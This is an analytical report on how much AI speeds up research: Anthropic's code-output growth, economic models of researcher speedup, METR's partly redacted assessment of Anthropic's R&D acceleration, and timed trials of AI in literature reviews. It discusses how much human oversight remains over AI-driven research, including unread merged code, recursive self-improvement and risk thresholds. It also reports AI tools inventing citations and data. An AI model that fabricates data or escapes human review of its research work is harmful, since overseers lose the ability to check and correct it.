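According to Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, reaching 2.5 times the earlier level in the fourth quarter, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in some places and 2021–2025 in others, but 2021–2024 is the natural comparison because output was flat until 2025. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

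Anthropic's staff used chatbots from 2023, copying short pieces of code into their editors, but code output per person didn't change. It began to climb when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster once Claude could work for hours without help. This timing suggests that an AI confined to answering questions would produce much less code. But the models improved greatly over the same period, and a 2026 model that only answered questions would be far more useful than a 2023 chatbot.

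Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree.

The figure is also an average over everyone who had merged code in the previous 12 months, so it doesn't show that the median engineer produces eight times as much. A small number of people running many agents could account for a large part of the increase. The figure includes product code too, so research would have gained less if most of the increase came from people building products for customers.

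### From code to a researcher's speedup

Kwa estimates how much more research a person produces if they write eight times as much code. His measure is the researcher speedup, the factor by which a researcher's total useful output rises. A speedup of 2 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

His simplest model uses the same square-root formula as METR's example of documents and pull requests, which economists call Cobb–Douglas. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, then:

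research output = √(code × other work)

Other work includes thinking, writing and discussing results. As in METR's example, people still spend half their time on coding and half on other work. The amount of other work therefore stays the same, and eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.83 times the research.

More generally, if coding took a share s of the researcher's time before AI, the speedup is 8^s. Kwa set s to a half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure about it. If coding took only a third of the time, the speedup is 2, and if it took 70%, it is about 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before 2025.

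### Why ease of substitution barely matters

The square-root formula also assumes a particular ease of substitution between code and other work. A researcher might be able to replace careful thought with many quick experiments, or might need a fixed amount of thought for every experiment. Kwa therefore uses a more general model, in which σ again measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Let g be the speed factor on coding. If researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, the researcher speedup U is:

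U = ((1 − s) + s·g^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Anthropic published the growth in code output, M, and not the coding speed factor g. The two differ because people change how much time they spend coding. They are related by:

M = g^σ · U^(1−σ)

At σ = 1, the second formula gives M = g, and the first approaches g^s, which is the simpler model again. For other values of σ, the two equations together determine both g and U. Kwa's results for s = 0.5 and M = 8 are:

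| Ease of substitution (σ) | Coding speed factor (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher speedup (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The result barely changes because a higher σ has two opposite effects. At σ = 0.5, code is a poor replacement for other work, so researchers respond to faster coding by cutting their coding time from 50% to 17% of the day. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast. The extra code isn't worth much, but they have about 1.7 times as much time for everything else.

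At σ = 2, code is a good substitute for other work. Researchers spend 83% of their time coding, so they need to be only 4.8 times as fast at it to produce eight times as much code. Each extra line is worth more, but they do only about a third as much other work as before, so the total is nearly the same.

That the two effects cancel so closely is a coincidence of the number 8. For σ near 1, a change in σ changes the logarithm of U by approximately:

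s(1 − s) · ((ln M)²/2 − ln M) · (σ − 1)

The middle term is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. At M = 8, it is only 0.08. The estimate depends more on σ as code output grows. With 20 times the code, the same equations give a speedup of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so the method will be much less informative about later models.

Kwa thinks code output is a better starting point than coding speed, because output also reflects how people chose to spend their time. If Anthropic had reported only that coding was eight times as fast, the researcher's speedup could range from 2.2 at σ = 0.5 to 4.5 at σ = 2.

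If coding and other work are perfect complements (σ = 0), researchers who used to spend half their day coding can't end up producing eight times the code. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their other work by spending the whole day on it, so they would need only twice as much code. In general, code output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of time originally spent coding.

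Kwa uses the same reasoning to argue that σ is at least 0.5. A lower value would mean that researchers code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. His argument depends on the assumption that they use their time well. In Demirer and colleagues' GitHub study, the best fit for autocomplete was σ = 0.25, for how code and human work combine into finished software. If σ were also 0.25 for research, Kwa's equations would imply that researchers code about 270 times as fast. Someone who believes that code and other work are poor substitutes could instead conclude that much of Anthropic's extra code isn't needed.

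### If AI speeds up important code less

AI probably helps more with scripts and simple tools than with code where a subtle mistake could ruin an expensive experiment. In another version of the model, Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, which can't easily replace each other. He assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code would come with a threefold speedup on high-stakes code. This lowers the researcher speedup to between 2.33 and 2.66.

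Kwa says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did, and this version contains an inconsistency. The rule for how researchers divide their coding time and the formula for the value of their code give different weights to the two kinds of code. With the same weights in both, the speedup is 2.76 rather than Kwa's 2.33 if low-stakes code took 90% of coding time before AI, and 2.40 rather than his 2.66 if it took 30%. This reverses which case has the larger speedup, but the range is about the same, so his conclusion that the speedup stays above 2 doesn't change.

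### Longer code, low-value code and wasted time

The greater risk is that some of the eightfold increase in code is padding. To estimate how much, Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI. Their changes were 1.22 to 2.57 times as long with AI (95% confidence interval). He takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which would reduce eight times the code to about 4.4 times. The simple model then gives a speedup of 2.1, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

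Kwa doubts that padding inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he has heard that newer models are not much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times should be real. Even if the entire first increase was padding, output would still have grown by a factor of 3.2, which implies a speedup of about 1.8 times. But the evidence about newer models is anecdotal, and people who no longer have time to read the code may not notice when it gets longer.

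Some of the extra code also comes from Cadillac tasks. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool for diagramming how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. If half of Anthropic's new output is worth a tenth as much per line as the code people used to write, eight times the code is worth 4.4 times as much, the same reduction as for padding.

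Such code has a minimum value if people choose sensibly what to build. Suppose a tool takes an hour to build with AI and would have taken 25 hours by hand. By choosing to build it, a researcher shows that it is worth at least an hour of ordinary work, or 4% of what the 25 hours would suggest. The model also already includes diminishing returns to extra code, especially when σ is low.

Some of the new work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service for outside software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so that estimate greatly overstates the value of the fixes.

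The third possibility is that researchers don't choose sensibly how to divide their time. Coding with agents can be fun, and METR's first trial showed that people keep using AI even when it slows them down. Suppose the square-root formula is right and AI makes coding 5.7 times as fast, but researchers enjoy it so much that they spend 70% of their time coding instead of half. They produce about eight times as much code (5.7 × 1.4) but only 60% as much other work. Their research output is multiplied by √(8 × 0.6), or about 2.2, whereas Kwa's method would give 2.83. If they had kept spending half their time coding, their output would have been multiplied by about 2.4.

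### Rush's objection and the gap between code and polls

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, including Nate Rush, who co-led the early-2025 trial. Rush accepts that a twofold speedup for a single researcher is plausible, but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure. He thinks AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and perhaps half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, and "then the argument falls apart". The square-root formula would then give a speedup of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which people the average covers.

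Kwa replies that the speedup would be below 2 only if the distortions were very large and AI helped little with other work. His first condition is too strong. The distortions from padding and low-value code multiply, so two moderate ones are enough, as Rush's numbers show. A smaller share of time spent coding would lower the speedup further. With 2.5 times the real code and a third of the time spent coding, the speedup is below 1.4.

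Kwa's second condition is more persuasive, because all these figures assume that AI helps only with code. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's 2.83 rises to 3.2 and Rush's 1.6 to 1.8. A speedup between 1.5 and 3 is therefore reasonable for mid-2026, but the code data can't narrow it much further. These speedups differ from the overall pace of research, which also depends on computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling that pace, and by November its estimate was 1.88, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

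The speedups reported in the polls would require large gains outside coding too. In the first quarter of 2026, the median researcher reported a 4x speedup, and code output was 5.8 times the old level. Under the square-root formula, that much code accounts for a speedup of only 2.4x, even if every line was as useful as before. To reach 4x, researchers would also have to do about 2.8 times as much other work (16 divided by 5.8). To reach the 12x that staff reported in October, they would have to do about seven times as much other work, even with 20 times the code. In June, Anthropic said that Claude remained far behind people at choosing which goals to pursue. The October model was newer, but a sevenfold gain in thinking, writing and planning would be a drastic change in four months.

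## METR's investigation of the pace of research at Anthropic

Staff polls and code output describe individual researchers, so METR also tried to measure the pace of Anthropic's research as a whole. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. They attributed most of the change to AI, and people at Anthropic told them that AI contributed mainly by assisting staff and much less by working alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

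### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, headcount, and records that credited progress to particular staff. It also saw code output, spending on running agents, and surveys in which each team estimated its gain from AI. METR interviewed about 15 people. The two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback.

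METR's investigation was limited even before the redactions. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could cut anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Several of the most important findings do depend on it. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so seeing it wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reports.

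Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. That is a reasonable argument for keeping training methods secret, but the cuts prevent outsiders from retracing how METR concluded that AI was the main cause of the faster progress.

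METR can claim some independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Its team also hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, thezvi says, so the finding didn't confirm its own forecast.

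### Index points per year

The public estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. A combined index is useful because models keep reaching the top of individual tests. METR compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (index points per year since October 2025) / (index points per year before)

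Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year. METR's estimate of 1.9 would then mean it rose by 19 points in the year to October 2026, which would have taken almost two years at the old rate. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a rise of 15 to 28 points. The point figures are invented but about the right size. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi treats 1.5 points as about a month of recent progress, or 18 points a year.

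The unreleased models mattered to the result. With only the public ones, Anthropic's index could have jumped once, with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and otherwise risen at its usual rate. In the example, a single jump of five points on top of the usual ten would give 15 points for the year and look like an acceleration of 1.5, even though the index would rise by only ten again the next year.

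Later models should improve on Mythos Preview at the old rate if the jump was a one-off, and faster if the pace itself has changed. METR had scores for three such models. According to The Indian Express, the one codenamed Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Thezvi thinks these results make the one-jump explanation untenable. Three models may be too few to support such a strong conclusion, but their scores are the most direct evidence against that explanation.

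METR's overall judgement is less precise than the 1.9 figure. It thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

### Why METR credits most of it to AI

Models get better partly because companies train them with more computing power each year, but this growth can explain an acceleration only if the growth has sped up. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra compute adds roughly the same number of index points each year. METR looked at Anthropic's training compute in many areas and says it is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

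Ruling out one cause of the acceleration doesn't show that AI was responsible, because Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, run more experiments, or found a few unusually good ideas. According to Infobae, METR estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR says that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But it also says the staff's answers, which reached 12x in informal polls, are hard to interpret, so they are weak support for a number like 80%.

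The timing also doesn't quite fit the AI explanation. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, but most of the rise in Anthropic's code output came only in 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later.

The 80% is a share of the increase, so it needs converting before anyone can compare it with the speed factors in other studies. In the example, the pace rose by nine points a year, and AI would account for 7.2 of them. Without that contribution the index would rise by 11.8 points a year instead of 19, so the extra help from AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The same arithmetic, which assumes that the different causes simply add up, gives these results for other values:

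| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI's share of the increase | Effect of AI on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.1 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.3 |

Anthropic's researchers already used chatbots and early agents in the baseline period, so the baseline rate includes any help they got from AI. If AI was already speeding up the research by 2025, its total effect by October 2026 was larger than the table suggests.

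### The objection about experiments

The last row of the table is close to what one economic objection to METR's estimate would imply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% leaves out the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of this compute, because untested ideas are worth little. Once he counts this compute, he estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below 50%.

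His argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Software progress means better models from the same training compute, and research labour includes work by both people and AI. If R&D compute stays fixed, labour has to rise 3.5-fold to double progress, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. If R&D compute rises in step with labour, each only needs to double. Labour then contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37, which multiply to 2, so labour accounts for 55% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's figure. He says his conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

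METR's finding on training compute doesn't address his argument, because the compute for training a model is budgeted separately from the compute for the experiments that lead up to it. But Anthropic's strong incentive to buy compute doesn't show how much it bought. R&D compute was also presumably growing before October 2025. If steady growth was already needed to keep up the old pace, compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before.

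If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth buying, AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup. An explanation of why progress accelerated could fairly include it, but a measure of how much faster people work with AI should not, because Anthropic would still have the machines if the AI were taken away.

Greenblatt's formula can also be used to compare METR's result with Kwa's estimate that coding agents made a researcher about 2.5 times as productive. If R&D compute is fixed and all progress on the index is software progress, a pace 1.6 times as fast requires about 2.4 times as much research labour (1.6 to the power 1/0.55), which is close to Kwa's estimate. But if half of the old ten points a year came from bigger training runs, which kept adding five points, then software progress rose from five points to 14, and AI's share of the increase would require about 3.7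 times as much labour. If AI's share is lower, as Tadepalli thinks, less labour is needed. The pace of research therefore gives some independent support for a researcher speedup of two or more, but not for any exact value.

### What counts as AI assistance

The Indian Express wrote that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR was more cautious about how people used AI. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it wrote "We were told" that the main route to faster research was AI assistance rather than "fully autonomous contributions", which METR did not measure itself. It did have internal documents on autonomous research to check the claim against, and McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

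The finding is some of the best evidence that an AI developer's research can speed up a great deal while people still direct it. METR looked at a whole company's research over a year and mainly measured how good the models became, which padded code and staff optimism can't directly inflate.

But "assistance" in this sense covers much more than answering questions. Suppose a researcher thinks of a cheaper way to train a model. She describes it to Claude, which writes the code, runs 20 small experiments overnight and charts the results. In the morning she decides that the idea works. This would probably count as assistance because she chose the question and judged the answer, even though she approved none of the steps in between. The contribution would be fully autonomous if Claude had also thought of the idea and decided that the results supported it.

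The finding is therefore consistent with any of the first three degrees of human control, in which AI only answers questions, a person approves each action, or a person reviews finished work. It could also fit some unreviewed work, if a researcher directs a project but merges parts of the code without reading them. The looser arrangements are probably more common, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026.

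METR didn't compare different degrees of control, so its investigation doesn't establish how much of the acceleration would remain if researchers had to approve every action. On the question of control, it shows only that Anthropic reached about twice its earlier pace without AI that runs its own research programme.

That may change, as METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

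### How far the 1.9 can be trusted

The confidence interval covers chance variation under one way of analysing the scores, and other choices move the estimate further. Lorica reports that METR's results run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. One possible reason is that Anthropic spent part of the year catching up with its rivals, which can be easier than finding something new. The 1.4 may also reflect slower change at those companies, which would be no reason to doubt the figure for Anthropic.

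The index mostly contains tasks whose answers are easy to check. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily because a program can grade the attempts. A model's score on the index might therefore rise faster than its ability to decide which experiment to run or to notice that a result makes no sense. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

The index can also understate how much a model speeds up research. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, but thezvi points to a much bigger jump on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic meant Model 2 for internal use, and thezvi guesses that the company didn't bother to train it in a broad range of skills. A model like that could speed up research considerably while barely raising the index.

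METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the earlier example was 12 points a year rather than ten, then 19 points is an acceleration of about 1.6. Part of the apparent speedup would then be a return to the normal rate, which could happen without AI.

Scripps News reports some disagreement within METR's team, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of the people who worked on the assessment reached the judgement of "about twice". The team had seen the hidden evidence, so it evidently wasn't strong enough to convince everyone.

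Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up, probably by more than a third and perhaps by a factor of two. There is also a fairly strong case that AI contributed a good part of this, given how heavily the staff used it. The 80% figure is much less certain than either conclusion.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates for months. In an August 2026 risk report, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that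 one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These criticisms are reasonable, because no available method can tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version could easily have imagined something like 1.3.

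| Anthropic's estimate | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Below 2 | Research with AI compared with research without it |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2, possibly above | The same, with more of the doubt shown |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | A minimum for the speedup |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, by early November | About 1.7 | Growth of the index |

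The rows can't be read as a trend, because the August figures compare research with and without AI, whereas the Haiku figure compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. The Opus figure is a lower limit, so it is compatible with all the others. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because it also uses data from newer unreleased models, but 1.7 is well within METR's interval. Later in November, Anthropic estimated 1.88.

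These distinctions matter in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities, contains thresholds for how much AI speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further after reading the November assessment and thought Anthropic had passed the point that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

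McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where the company stood in relation to that policy.

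## Tools for searching and reviewing scientific literature

Researchers also use AI to find papers, pick out the relevant ones and summarise them. This kind of help is the closest to a system that only answers questions, because the AI reads and reports while a person decides what to do with the answer. In four experiments that timed whole reviews or data extraction, people were about 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast with AI. In a fifth, very small experiment, they were about 2.7 times as fast at extraction. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and most concerned systematic reviews in medicine, where reviewers must follow strict standards and other people can check the results.

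### The steps of a review, and what AI does in each

A systematic review tries to find every study that bears on a question, following rules that the reviewers set in advance. The main steps are:

- Search. Reviewers query databases such as PubMed with long strings of keywords, which usually return thousands of irrelevant papers. AI can suggest synonyms and write the query.
- Screening. They read titles and abstracts, then the full text of anything promising, and keep the studies that meet their criteria. AI can apply the criteria to each paper or rank the papers by likely relevance.
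- Data extraction. They copy details such as the number of patients and the outcomes into a table. AI can fill in a first version.
- Synthesis. They combine the results, sometimes by averaging them statistically (a meta-analysis), and write conclusions. AI can draft summaries.

AI can also draft reviewers' judgements about whether flaws in each study's design could have biased its results. But *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a survey of earlier studies, concludes that although language models can write search queries, they can't yet search or screen studies alone as reliably as a systematic review requires.

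*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) estimates how long a team of epidemiologists and an AI system each take per article. Multiplying these estimates by the average number of articles shows how the hours are spent.

| Step | Articles | Hours for people | Hours for AI to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | 9,132 | 76 to 152 | 1.6 |
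| Screening full texts | 1,102 | 37 to 110 | 0.6 |
| Extracting data | 395 | 198 | 13.4 |

The last column shows how long the computers ran, not how long people worked, and it excludes any checking. Dividing one column by the other therefore doesn't give a speed factor.

The measured speedup depends heavily on what is timed. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one reviewer took 1,176 minutes to screen 1,131 records, while GPT-5.4 took about 46 minutes, making it about 25 times as fast. But the person using GPT-5.4 spent only a minute or two on the task, according to a rough estimate made afterwards, and counting only that person's time gives a speedup of roughly 600 to 1,200 times. Neither figure is the speedup for a reviewer who has to vouch for the result. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) lists how long reviews take,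 including human validation and oversight, as one of the questions that earlier research had neglected.

### One review done twice

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, ran with two UK government departments between January and March 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience separately reviewed the evidence on how new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI, and the other used Claude 2, ChatGPT 4, and the AI search tools for scientific papers Elicit and Consensus. The team timed the whole review process, including checking and rewriting.

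| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 | 1.44 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 | 0.71 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 | 2.27 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | 1.76 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 | 0.68 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | 1.30 |

The researcher with AI finished the first draft 1.57 times as fast as the researcher without it (63.5 hours against 99.5). The AI-assisted draft then needed extra revision, which used up about a quarter of the time saved. Senior staff found it stilted and repetitive, and it tended to present findings separately where the other draft connected them. The staff also knew which draft was AI-assisted, and several said they were more suspicious of it, so some of the extra revision may have come from distrust that a blind comparison would have removed.

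The speedup in searching is also smaller than it looks, because the researcher with AI collected a first list of only 35 studies, compared with 77 by hand. Searching and selecting together took 33 hours without AI, for a final 20 studies, and 30 hours with it, for a final 22. But the hours with AI include four spent trying out tools, which a second review wouldn't need. Without those four hours, the overall speedup factor would be 1.36.

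Only one person worked in each condition, so the result can't separate the effect of AI from the difference between the two people. If one researcher works 30% faster than the other, that would explain the whole gap. Egan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise effectively a case study.

The finished reviews were similar in quality, but only four of the 38 studies cited appeared in both. The AI-assisted review cited more studies about the UK (11 against four) and more from before 2010 (eight against one), although the brief was about recent technology. Nobody had a definitive list of relevant studies to check against, so it isn't clear which researcher missed more.

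### Timing and marking data extraction

Data extraction is easier to test because most items have a right answer. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction done entirely by people with extraction done first by Claude (versions 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet) and then checked by a person. The comparison took place within six real systematic reviews covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced an answer settled the disagreements.

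Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, reports that AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The median time was 84 minutes with AI and 125 without, a speed factor of 1.49. With AI, 91.0% of items were correct, compared with 89.0% without. Major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion, were about equally common (2.5% with AI and 2.7% without).

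The effect of AI assistance varied a lot between reviews. The median time fell from 113 minutes to 45 in a review on tobacco use, but rose from 60 to 85 in one on nerve blocks for pain after surgery. Gartlehner and colleagues had trouble tracking time consistently, so some of that variation may come from poor records.

These timings show roughly how much time human control adds to this kind of work. A language model can extract data from a paper in a few minutes, so most of the 84 minutes was presumably human work, much of it checking. A reviewer who accepted Claude's table without reading it would have spent almost no time on it. Faster models would barely reduce the 84 minutes, but more accurate ones might if people spent less time on corrections or felt able to check only a sample.

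Without human checks, accuracy would suffer more for some systems and tasks than for others. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), AI extracted only 73% of items correctly on average, and it made at least one error in every study. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports an average accuracy of 92%, but only 58% for one item, the time between a patient's infection and joining the study. A reviewer could save time by checking that item in every study and spot-checking the rest, but someone would first have to find out which item the AI often gets wrong.

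*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized trial in Japan. Five infectious-disease specialists each read four papers related to mpox and filled in a form with a summary, an assessment and a proposed clinical action. For some papers, they also got a summary from OpenAI's o3 model. The form took 27.5 minutes on average with o3's summary and 34.5 without, a speedup factor of 1.25. Adjusted for differences between people and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost. That interval corresponds to a speedup factor between about 0.96 and 2.

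The AI helped only with the summary, so the speedup on that part was probably larger. Part of the gain may have come from translation, because the participants were native Japanese speakers, the papers were in English and the AI's summaries were in Japanese, though participants without the summaries could use translation software. Measured accuracy was 100% in both conditions, but one specialist marked the answers for whether they conveyed the intended meaning, a much looser test than checking thousands of separate numbers. The system gave o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, perhaps half of a typical one, so the test could easily have missed errors about the second half.

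*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a similar result from a pilot with two medical researchers. Average time per extraction task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds, a 1.37-fold speedup, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

Across these four comparisons, people saved between 20% and 33% of their time. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports larger savings in a pilot of a system called TrialMind. The two participants took 44% less time to screen papers when the system had ranked them. They took about 63% less time to extract data when they verified and corrected the system's version. But each participant extracted data from only five studies with AI and five without, so the estimate for extraction is rough.

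In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), about half the users of another review system estimated that it saved 25% to 50% of the usual time, and 27% estimated that it saved more than half. These estimates may be accurate, since the system was different, but developers and Anthropic's staff have also tended to report larger gains than other measurements support.

### Finding what the AI missed

A person can check an extracted number by looking it up in the paper. Checking for missed studies is much harder, because they are somewhere among the papers the AI rejected.

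The usual measure is recall (also called sensitivity), the share of relevant studies that screening keeps. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two open models that the reviewers ran on their own computers had a recall of 67.5% and 80%. Even the better model would have lost one relevant study in five if nobody had checked the papers it rejected. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o kept every study that people eventually included in a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. In a simulation, using the model cut the screening workload by 65% to 85%. But the reviewers had first refined their prompts on 1,045 records with known answers, and a team starting a new review would have to screen such a set by hand.

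To see how checking affects the time saved, consider the reviewer who screened 1,131 records at about a minute each. Suppose an AI keeps 226 of those records and rejects the other 905.

| What the reviewer reads | Minutes | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, without AI | 1,176 | 1 |
| Only the records the AI kept | 235 | 5.0 |
| Those, plus 200 rejected records chosen at random | 443 | 2.7 |
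| Those, plus every rejected record | 1,176 | 1 |

If the AI wrongly rejected five relevant studies, the random sample of 200 would contain none of them 29% of the time. So even a check that nearly doubles the reviewer's work can easily give false reassurance. Reading every rejected record would be safer, but the AI would then save no time. It makes more sense to have the AI rank the rejected records so that the reviewer can start with the borderline cases. This helps catch relevant papers that the AI was unsure about, but not ones that it confidently misjudged or that a system deliberately tried to hide.

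Reviewers often have two people screen every paper because one person can miss relevant studies. AI should not be held to perfect recall either. An AI could replace the second person, which would save at most half of the screening time, and a person would still decide on every paper.

### False citations and invented data

AI tools also introduce false information. When Egan and colleagues tried Google's Bard, it suggested plausible papers, but the links sometimes led to different papers. When they asked Claude 2 to write about a batch of summaries together, it introduced errors that were sometimes hard to spot. It did better with one paper at a time.

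Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested Elicit and ChatGPT for data extraction in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* and counted seven invented items, or 4% of the data. They suggest having one person and one AI extract the data separately, then having a second person compare the two versions. This would catch most inventions, since the first person is unlikely to make up the same number as the AI. Some invented data still gets past human checking. In Gartlehner's larger study, it made up 0.8% of all items with AI and 0.5% without.

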